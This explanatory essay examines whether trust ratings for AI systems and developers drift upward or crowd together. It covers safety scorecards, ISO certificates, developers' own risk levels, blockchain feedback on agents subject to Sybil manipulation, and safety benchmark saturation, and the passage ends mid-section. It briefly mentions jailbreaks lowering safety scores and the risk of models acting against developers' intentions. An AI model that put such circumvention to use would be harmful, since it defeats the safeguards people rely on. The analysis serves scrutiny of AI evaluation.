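# Why trust ratings for AI systems drift upward and stop discriminating

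## What is a trust rating, and when does it stop being useful?

A trust rating is a short public summary of evidence that its reader cannot check. A bond's letter grade summarizes a borrower's accounts and prospects for investors who will not audit them, and a degree class summarizes several years of coursework for employers who will not re-mark it. AI now has such ratings. Outside reviewers grade AI companies, auditors certify them, researchers score their models on standard tests, users leave feedback, and the companies publish their own risk levels.

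The history of older ratings gives some reason to watch AI trust ratings for upward drift. In credit markets, staff appraisal and university grading, many ratings rose until nearly everyone was near the top and a high rating no longer helped anyone choose. Other ratings stayed steady or became stricter.

People need trust ratings because they cannot check AI systems themselves. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) separates two sorts of hidden quality. "Credence attributes" become visible only after many observations or at great cost: a single customer will rarely spot a biased system, but an organisation that collects thousands of its decisions might. "Potemkin attributes" cannot be seen from outside, however long one looks. For example, only insiders know whether a developer tested a model thoroughly before release. Publishing more would help only up to a point,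 because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and the details take expertise to interpret (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). So somebody has to examine the evidence on the public's behalf and report briefly. But readers who cannot check the evidence also cannot easily notice when the grades become too lenient.

### Five kinds of rating for AI

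Developers rate their own systems. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI has written for handling dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Higher levels on this scale mean greater danger, so a rating that is too generous is a risk level that is too low.

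A scorecard is a set of grades comparing developers, published by an outside body they do not pay. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which no company scored above a C+ in July 2026.

A certifier is an organisation that issues certificates attesting that a system or a developer meets a standard. According to CEPA, a think tank, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To get one, a company must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The certificate covers that process and doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT answers correctly or that nobody can misuse Claude. Private firms carry out the inspections, and such work is usually rated-party-pays, meaning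 that whoever wants the rating pays the rater, as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies.

Trust ratings could borrow a feature from audit opinions, which are similar to certificates. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI developer should state how thorough it was, on a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody can yet perform an audit at either of the top two levels. Two companies with the same clean opinion may therefore have faced very different scrutiny.

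Test scores don't depend on a judge's opinion of the company. HELM Safety, a test suite from Stanford University, averages a model's results on five sets of prompts that cover topics such as social bias, self-harm and harassment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1.

The newest kind of trust rating is feedback from users or from other AI agents, programs that act and make purchases on someone's behalf. ERC-8004, a protocol that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets almost anyone post a score for an agent so that strangers can check it before doing business with that agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected more than 150,000 feedback records from three blockchains and found that the scores clustered toward the top of the scale.

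### Four things that look alike on a chart

Suppose that the share of A grades in a rating rises from 30 to 80 per cent over ten years. This may be rating inflation, where ratings go up without a matching rise in the quality of what they describe. Real improvement would produce the same increase. There may also be a ceiling effect, where scores crowd at the maximum because the test has become too easy to separate those who take it. Another possibility is rating compression, where ratings crowd into a few categories and different cases receive the same mark.

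These overlap, because real improvement on a fixed test eventually produces a ceiling effect, and a ceiling effect is one way to get compression. But ratings can also compress without drifting upward. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label "very low" couldn't show the increase, so the company added it in words. By August the label itself had changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate to "low" for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions where much depends on it). rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's document, notes a ceiling effect as well: the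 company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, which made it less sure of its "low" rating in that category.

*17 Validation*, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), requires banks to check their internal credit ratings for calibration (whether outcomes match the estimates) and discriminative power (whether the ratings put risks in the right order). A paper on validating such systems from the BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, also treats the two as separate properties. Discrimination here is the statistical term for separating better cases from worse ones, not unfair treatment. A rater can have either property without the other. If a bank gives every borrower a 2 per cent chance of default, and 2 per cent of them do default, its ratings are perfectly calibrated but don't discriminate at all. If a bank with well-calibrated ratings moves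 every borrower up one grade, on a scale with room to spare, the ratings keep their order but are no longer calibrated. Pure inflation therefore distorts what the grades mean, compression makes them less useful for comparing borrowers, and the familiar collapse toward the top of the scale does both.

No amount of staring at the grades will settle which of the four has happened. That takes evidence from outside the rating.

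The best evidence of whether ratings are right is an outcome that somebody measures independently. Banks can wait and count defaults, but AI so far has only counts of reported incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Stanford HAI cautions that the database's coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent cases, and the count also rises as more people use AI. A rater accused of leniency could accept all 362 incidents and still maintain that the ratings were right.

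When there is no outcome to check ratings against, a fixed reference can show whether the standard has changed. Today's rater can regrade a file from five years ago with the date removed, and if it now earns a higher mark, the standard has slipped. Another method is to give the same test to different groups of people and compare their results. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, does this for GCSEs, the exams that pupils sit at about 16. Its *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) describes a short test in English and maths that has run since 2017, with a new sample of pupils each time and the first year as the benchmark. Ofqual's *Background report National Reference Test information* explains that the questions stay the same from year to year so that each year's results can be compared with earlier ones. Over 13,500 pupils took part in 2026, according to Ofqual's *National Reference Test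 annual statement 2026* (2026).

Lower grade boundaries and more top grades can reflect real improvement rather than inflation. Pupils had been doing better in maths on the unchanged reference test for several years, and that summer Ofqual had exam boards set the upper grade boundaries lower than they would otherwise have been. More pupils got top grades, and an Ofqual director, quoted in Schools Week's *GCSE results day 2026* (2026), called the change "a genuine improvement in what students know, understand and can do". In English the test showed no clear, sustained change, and Ofqual ordered no adjustment. The maths evidence is less direct above grade 7, where the test picked up the rise, though Ofqual judged it "highly likely" that the higher grades had improved too. A fixed test also stays trustworthy only as long as nobody prepares for it.

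| Explanation | An old case, rated again today | Independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Earns a higher grade than it first did | No better, although grades rose |
| Compression | Earns the same grade as old cases known to be better or worse | Differ widely within one grade |
| Ceiling effect | Earns the same score as before; a harder test separates the top scorers | Can differ among the top scorers |
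| Real improvement | Earns the same grade as before, below today's typical case | Better, in step with the grades |

### How much a grade can convey

A small calculation shows how little a crowded top grade is worth. Take 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are unsafe. A lenient rater gives an A to 95 per cent of the unsafe systems and to 99 per cent of the safe ones. That makes 95 unsafe systems with an A and 891 safe ones, 986 in all. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that an A-rated system is unsafe is

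(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096.

Seeing an A should lower a buyer's estimate of the risk that a system is unsafe only slightly, from 10 per cent to about 9.6 per cent. A lower grade should raise it to about 36 per cent, because 5 of the 14 systems that get one are unsafe. A lower grade is therefore still a useful warning, but 95 of the 100 unsafe systems get an A.

A stricter rater might give an A to 20 per cent of the unsafe systems and 90 per cent of the safe ones. Only about 2.4 per cent of the systems with an A would then be unsafe. But this rater would mark down 90 safe systems instead of 9, and their makers would complain.

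Entropy, a measure from information theory, is rougher but can be calculated without knowing which systems are really safe. It is the average amount of information gained by learning which grade a case received, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of cases with each grade. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. If a rater uses five grades equally often, their entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If 90 per cent of cases get the top grade, 8 per cent the next and 2 per cent the third, entropy falls to about 0.54 bits, and a reader can learn at most a quarter as much from a typical grade.

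Entropy gives only an upper bound because it counts every difference between grades, including meaningless ones. Grades chosen by rolling a five-sided die would have the full 2.32 bits. The lenient rater above does little better, since the split between an A and anything lower has an entropy of about 0.11 bits, of which only about 0.005 bits concern whether the system is safe.

Scores can vary widely without being informative, and the agent ratings on ERC-8004 come close to this. Of the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, Base has the most spread-out scores, with many at 100 and many near zero. Judged by entropy alone, its ratings would look the most informative. But 99.3 per cent of its feedback records contain no evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent, neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some of the spread also comes from mixed units, because reviewers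 on Base use the same field for yes-or-no answers, entered as 1 or 0, and for revenues, which run into the thousands. Simply demanding more varied scores to make ratings discriminate better could produce similar results.

### Ranking cases and certifying a threshold

Whether crowding matters depends on what the rating is for. Some ratings rank cases, so that a buyer can choose the better of two suppliers. Others certify that a case meets a threshold. Every airliner in service has a certificate of airworthiness, which is useful even though it doesn't show which aircraft is best. A pass/fail rating that every case passes has zero entropy, but it still works if every case deserves to pass.

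A careful rater and a lenient one can give the same number of A grades. Suppose that only 14 of the 1,000 systems are unsafe, and that a careful rater catches all 14 and gives every other system an A. This rater gives 986 A grades, as the lenient rater did, but now an A means that the system is safe. The lenient rater passed too many of the unsafe systems, which a chart of grades does not show.

A threshold rating has to be judged by different questions from a ranking. Cihon and colleagues name two ways a certificate can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", some holders do not meet the criteria, or some who meet them cannot get certified. In "means-ends decoupling", every holder meets the criteria, but meeting them does not achieve the scheme's purpose. The six large holders of ISO/IEC 42001 may all deserve their certificates, but a customer can't use the standard to find out which of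 them has the safest product. A customer who wants to know whether any of them is safe enough has to ask how much a sound management process makes the product safer.

Scorecards are for ranking, so they become less useful when scores bunch together. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading companies' risk policies from A to F, in the hope that public comparison will set off a "race to the top", but concedes that graders may find it difficult to tell the six tiers apart. Readers can also mistake a ranking for a certification, though the company in first place may still fall short of any sensible threshold. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's scores "are not certifications" of how safely a given model performs in use.

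Developers' own risk levels are thresholds, though they look like a ranking. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model is capable of in one field, while Anthropic's "low" describes how much risk the company thinks there is overall, with its safeguards taken into account. Because the same model could receive both labels, they don't show that one company's model is more dangerous than the other's.

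## Have ratings of AI systems and developers drifted upward so far?

Ratings of AI systems and developers have mostly not drifted upward so far. On two public scorecards of AI developers, average scores rose at first and then fell back. The risk levels developers assign to their own systems have moved toward more danger. Feedback on AI agents does cluster near the top of its scale, but much of it seems to come from coordinated accounts, and it covers too few months to show a trend. For certificates, nobody can tell whether there has been upward drift without knowing how many applicants failed.

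### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether the company protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains. Not every expert graded every domain, and they could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps each expert's grades confidential.

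Reviewers grade companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. If every company became safe, all of them could earn an A, which is how a trust rating should work. But this also means that only the written grading scale and reviewers' interpretation of it keep the average grade from drifting.

The first scores appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and three more editions have followed. Reviewers have graded six companies in all four editions.

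| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
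| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The average grade rose by half a point in a year and then slipped. Some of the rise may come from changes in the index. The first edition had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and by December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was using 35. The grading panel went from seven experts to six and then to eight. With these changes, the published grades aren't enough to determine how much of the rise came from improvement by the companies.

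The December 2025 and July 2026 ratings are easier to compare because the institute kept all 35 indicators, adding only two, and six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel. Reviewers graded eight companies both times. Letter grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, rose for Meta, and stayed the same for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. Numerical scores fell for seven of the eight, though Anthropic's fell by only 0.01, and a drop of just 0.03 lowered OpenAI's grade from C+.

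Did the two new indicators cause the fall? They cover serious safety incidents and military use, and both belong to a domain called Current Harms. If they had dragged the grades down, that domain should have suffered most. Instead its grade rose for four of the eight companies, held for two and fell for two. (Four of the domain's other indicators are safety benchmarks, whose scores tend to climb, so the new indicators may still have cost companies something.)

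The survey probably mattered more. Meta skipped it in December but answered it in 2026, and was the only company whose score rose. xAI answered in December but not in 2026, and lost 0.52 points. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. But DeepSeek didn't answer either time and lost 0.55 points, so the survey can't explain all the changes in score.

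Small changes in these scores deserve little weight. If one of four reviewers gives a domain a B instead of a C, the domain score rises by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI's whole drop. The Future of Life Institute reported scores for DeepSeek of 0.37 in July 2025, 1.02 in December and 0.47 the following July. It seems more likely that reviewers had little evidence and read it differently each time than that the company's safety practices improved that much and worsened again within a year.

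The best check would be to compare the grades that the six returning reviewers gave the same company on both occasions, but those grades are confidential. The institute publishes the grading sheets that reviewers worked from, so a later panel could regrade the 2026 evidence and show whether grading had become more lenient.

Reviewers have most likely become lenient, if at all, about safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous models. In July 2026 the panel complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development, which had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the same finding. Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. Both companies had published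 fuller frameworks in the meantime, which could justify a better grade. Because reviewers choose their own weights, an outsider can't tell how much the added detail offset the weaker promises.

The grades still distinguish between companies. In July 2026, the nine companies received five different grades, with an entropy of about 2.2 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five grades. The scale also has plenty of room at the top. Anthropic has scored just below 2.7, the minimum for a B-, for three editions, and no company has scored higher.

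### Does an advocacy group have reasons to grade low?

The Future of Life Institute openly wants AI companies to behave differently. In its summary of the July 2025 edition, the institute said that competition can push companies to put profit ahead of safety, and that it convenes the panel "to improve incentives". Low grades support that argument better than high ones. Companies also get credit on one of the institute's indicators for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. A company could oppose such a ban and still be careful with its own models.

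Some of the graders are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates regulating AI. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the July 2026 grades. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, presents the results to journalists. He told Fortune (2025) that the companies lack a plan for safely managing the superintelligence that many of them are pursuing, and that reviewers had found this "kind of jarring".

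There are also reasons not to grade too low. The institute leaves the grading to outside experts, whom it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also needs the companies' cooperation, and a company that expects an F whatever it does has little reason to fill in a survey. And competition to be the safest company works only if improving can raise a company's grade.

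A comparison with ratings from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, suggests that the institute's panel is not unusually harsh. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33 and Google DeepMind 20, and the median was 18. The institute's panel grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, and in December 2025 it gave those three companies' frameworks a C+ each.

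A percentage doesn't convert neatly to a letter grade, and SaferAI marks low by design because it measures AI companies against practices from nuclear power and aviation. Still, a C+ is a more favourable rating than 20 per cent. Both raters found that Anthropic and OpenAI have relatively good frameworks, but their agreement is weaker support than it would be from independent raters, because SaferAI gave the institute its underlying evidence for the 2026 edition. They disagree about Meta, which SaferAI put one point ahead of Google DeepMind and the institute's panel put well behind.

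If a panel always marks half a grade too low, every company's grade is misleading, but the trend across editions is still right. The trend is wrong if reviewers become stricter or more lenient over time, and it is plausible that these reviewers have become stricter. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, complained in July 2026 that companies had backed away from promises to match their safety measures to what their systems can do. A reviewer who judges safety measures by that standard will expect more each year as the systems become more capable, so a company could improve its practices and still get the same C+.

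SaferAI's ratings don't yet show whether companies have improved, because its 2024 and 2025 scores measure different things. Its first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company had published and used a five-point scale. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, no company came close to scoring above 4, which would have counted as strong. By July 2025 SaferAI was using its 65 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported, and it now assesses only the frameworks.

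Stelling and colleagues say they will keep their method fixed from now on, which should make later trends easier to interpret. But a company can raise its score on a fixed checklist for documents by writing better promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and give xAI's promise to share evaluation results as an example of one that meant little. xAI made the promise in its framework, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. If SaferAI's scores rise over the next few years, somebody will have to check whether the companies changed anything besides the documents.

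SaferAI also has a possible conflict of interest. It helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which then ranked third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in the paper and published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check and dispute G42's marks, which they can't do with the confidential grades from the institute's reviewers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

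Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities also score developers on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 37 points in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method each time, so these averages don't by themselves show inflation followed by a correction.

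In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies on information that was already public. In 2024 it used the same 100 indicators but scored the fourteen companies that agreed to submit reports. These companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score. The index measures disclosure, and companies did disclose more, so this rise is not rating inflation. But the 2024 average probably overstated the transparency of the whole industry, because only companies willing to write a report were scored.

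The researchers changed the indicators for the first time in the 2025 edition and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored companies that had not sent a report, so companies could no longer stay out of the index by not sending one. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37. IBM and Writer improved, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history.

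Newcomers also pulled the average down. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some of the remaining fall is real, because companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from harder questions. Scoring the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators would show how much.

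Companies have some control over these scores. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found that companies which wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A developer that stops submitting reports can therefore expect a lower score even if its practices stay the same. Credit rating agencies face pressure in the opposite direction, because an issuer can take its business to a more generous agency. Companies don't pay to be included in the transparency index, so an unhappy company can only stop cooperating.

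The index also shows scores bunching together without drifting upward. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five were in the exact middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, these developers will tend to score just high enough to avoid embarrassment, and a customer choosing among them will learn little from their scores, however strict the researchers are.

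### Developers' own risk levels

In 2026, the best-known changes in developers' ratings of themselves were toward more risk, even though developers have a motive to report little danger. Anthropic's risk label went from "very low" to "low", and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, one step above "High".

This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies keep their labels reassuring whatever their models can do. But the labels could still be inaccurate. The models became much more capable over the same months, so a company could raise its stated level by one step while the danger rose by two.

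OpenAI's rating is also ambiguous evidence of candour, because a "Critical" capability is impressive. A company might be happy to tell customers and investors that its model can break into well-defended systems. Anthropic's label is harder to explain as advertising, because it describes the risk that remains after safeguards, and a higher remaining risk doesn't make a model more appealing.

A rating of remaining risk depends on how much credit the company gives its own safeguards. When a model was too weak to help with, say, a biological weapon, its developer could use capability tests to justify calling the risk low. Once the model can help, a "low" rating rests on filters, monitoring and security, which outsiders find much harder to examine, so the rating can stay the same while the evidence behind it gets weaker. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post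 from the effective altruism community, sums up this change in its title.

The baseline can move as well. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This is sensible because if criminals can already use a rival's equally capable model, one more adds less danger. But suppose that companies take turns releasing models, and each is 10 per cent riskier than the last. After ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times where it started, even though every developer can truthfully report a small increase. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively.

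None of the six companies has to apply its framework in this way, and the higher levels that Anthropic and OpenAI announced suggest that the mechanism has not become dominant. The mechanism would be easier to rule out if every developer also rated its models against a fixed baseline, such as a world with no AI models or with only those available in 2023.

Readers also can't compare one company's levels with another's, because each company defines its own and can redefine them. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a guide to the policies as of 2025, lists "capability thresholds" at Anthropic, "critical capability levels" at Google DeepMind, and "High" and "Critical" capabilities at OpenAI. There is no common scale that would show whether one developer has become more lenient than the others.

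### Feedback on AI agents

Feedback on ERC-8004, the blockchain registry of AI agents, looks more like the familiar inflated ratings than any other AI ratings so far. Xiong and colleagues found a tall spike at 100 on Ethereum, while most scores on BNB Smart Chain lie between 70 and 80. Scores are widely spread only on Base. The data cover only late January to mid-May 2026, so they show that scores are high but not whether they have risen.

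Lenient judgment is a poor explanation for these scores, because most of the raters left no sign of having seen the work they were rating. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating that agent, but anyone else can post a score without having used it. The other two blockchains are no better than Base in this respect, as 98.7 per cent of records on Ethereum and 100 per cent on BNB Smart Chain contain no evidence of any dealings with the agent.

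To test whether honest customers had just not attached receipts, Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers on Base who had sent any payment of the type that agents there usually accept. Only 6.2 per cent had done so, and they wrote about 5 per cent of the feedback. Some of the other reviewers may be genuine, since a free trial would leave no payment behind, but it is hard to believe that most are.

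Xiong and colleagues also looked for Sybil attacks, in which one operator poses as many reviewers. A new blockchain account needs a little money to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records who sent it. The researchers traced each reviewer's first funds to their source and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base.

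Shared funding alone doesn't prove coordination, because unrelated reviewers can get their first coins from the same exchange. The reviewers' behaviour makes coordination more likely. Groups with a common source of funds worked through long lists of agents, leaving the same few scores and the same labels on each. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers posted 29,444 records, about 387 each.

The flagged reviewers also don't always give high scores. For agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the researchers recalculated scores without the flagged part. On Ethereum the typical score fell by 11 points, which is consistent with friends inflating an agent's rating. But on BNB Smart Chain it rose by about 9 points, so the flagged accounts there had been giving lower scores than other reviewers. Generous customers would have pushed scores up on both. Removing the flagged feedback also left 78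 per cent of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 87 per cent on Base with no rating.

Manipulation is also very easy. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants the average to become t needs only one new rating, with the value

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but not manipulation with ratings inside that range, because the typical agent needs only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. Posting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents.

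The scores would stay unreliable even if every honest reviewer became stricter, because an attacker could outvote them for a few cents. It would be more useful to require evidence that a reviewer dealt with the agent, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, and to limit how much any one funder's accounts can influence a score.

### Certificates

Lists of companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, or AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, show only that each company passed. Outsiders can measure drift only if certifiers also publish the applications they refused and the certificates they withdrew. Otherwise, outsiders can't calculate a pass rate, and a growing list could mean either that certifiers have become more lenient or that more companies have applied.

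Suppose a certifier passes 40 of 50 applicants in one year and 190 of 200 the next. The number of new certificate holders grows almost fivefold, but only the rise in the pass rate, from 80 to 95 per cent, is relevant to leniency. That rise doesn't prove the certifier became more lenient, because consultants may have taught applicants what the auditors look for, or companies with poor chances may have withdrawn before the final inspection. To distinguish leniency from these explanations, a second auditor would have to reassess some first-year files without knowing the original results, and see whether companies that failed then would pass now.

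The record of other outside checks has a similar gap. SaferAI gave all twelve developers 0 per cent for promising that outside evaluators may write their reports independently and without suppression. The closest to an exception is Z.ai, which was not among the twelve and which the Future of Life Institute credited in December 2025 with letting evaluators publish their safety results uncensored. When a developer can decide whether a report appears, a run of favourable reports would be weak evidence of either safe models or rating inflation. The missing promise doesn't show that the twelve developers have suppressed bad results.

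## Why do AI safety test scores pile up near the maximum?

AI safety scores pile up near the maximum partly because many of the tests measure whether models refuse plainly harmful requests, and models have become better at this. A model can also score well because it is more capable in general, because its developer tried several versions and published the best result, or because the grader missed failures. Readers therefore learn little from a high score unless they know how the model got it.

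### Better models on easy tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model in July, contains some scores that pile up near the maximum and others that spread out. In the simplest test, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests one at a time, in seven languages and across 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted how often the answer gave no help with the harm. In a harder test, an older Claude model played a user who tried to steer a conversation toward a harmful outcome, using a persona and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. Opus 5 passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout.

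| Model | Single requests, all areas | Single requests, suicide and self-harm | Conversations, suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 61% (± 10) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 99.7% | 54% (± 14) |

These figures are for the models on their own. The four models available in Anthropic's consumer app, where they are given standing instructions on how to handle risky subjects, scored between 85 and 96 per cent on the conversations.

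Part of the drop between the last two columns occurs because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If a model got each reply right 97 per cent of the time, independently, it would get ten in a row right only about 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰). The scripted users are also harder to handle than most real ones. Still, people in distress tend to have conversations, and a score of 99 per cent on single requests does little to predict how a model will handle them.

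Scores on the conversation test are well below the maximum, but it can't rank the five models reliably either. Its margins of error are so wide that even the ranges for the best and worst models overlap. To tell good models apart, a test has to be hard enough to keep their scores below the maximum and long enough to narrow the margins of error.

On child safety, Opus 5 gave a harmless answer to every harmful request, and Anthropic wrote that it had "saturated benchmarks" (standard tests for comparing models). Such tests remain useful as a minimum standard.

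Scores near the maximum sometimes fall. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on single harmful requests, mainly because its answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating sometimes included too much practical detail. Anthropic also reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to such requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A developer that only wanted its scores to rise could have changed the test or left those results out.

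Some of the longer-term rise is probably real. Stanford HAI reports that models from 2023 scored lower than recent ones on Stanford's HELM Safety tests. But improvement on ordinary requests doesn't always carry over to attacks. AILuminate, another safety test, rated most systems "good" or "very good" in normal use. When testers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, nearly every system's score dropped, some by a full grade.

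Other AI tests have run out of room as well. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly of abilities such as reasoning and coding. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest level anyone has reached and chance could explain the differences between them. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. Calling the result R, they calculated a saturation index of

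exp(−R²),

which is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated chance variation. They used the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 99 per cent on such a test and the fifth-best scores 98, the index is 0.93, which is "very high". Counting all 500 questions lowers it to 0.18, which is "low". When the researchers tried counting every question, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed. Counting every question can only lower the index, so 29 is a generous count.

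Their evidence about what prevents saturation is also mixed. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy helps. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula reflects the smaller role of chance in longer tests.

### When a safety test measures general ability

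In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues examined in *Safetywashing* how much safety tests measure besides general ability. They gave each of 26 chatbots a single ability score, based on twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in their results on those tests. The researchers then compared the chatbots' ranking on each safety test with their ranking on ability. A figure of 100 per cent would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and a negative figure means that abler chatbots tended to do worse on the safety test.

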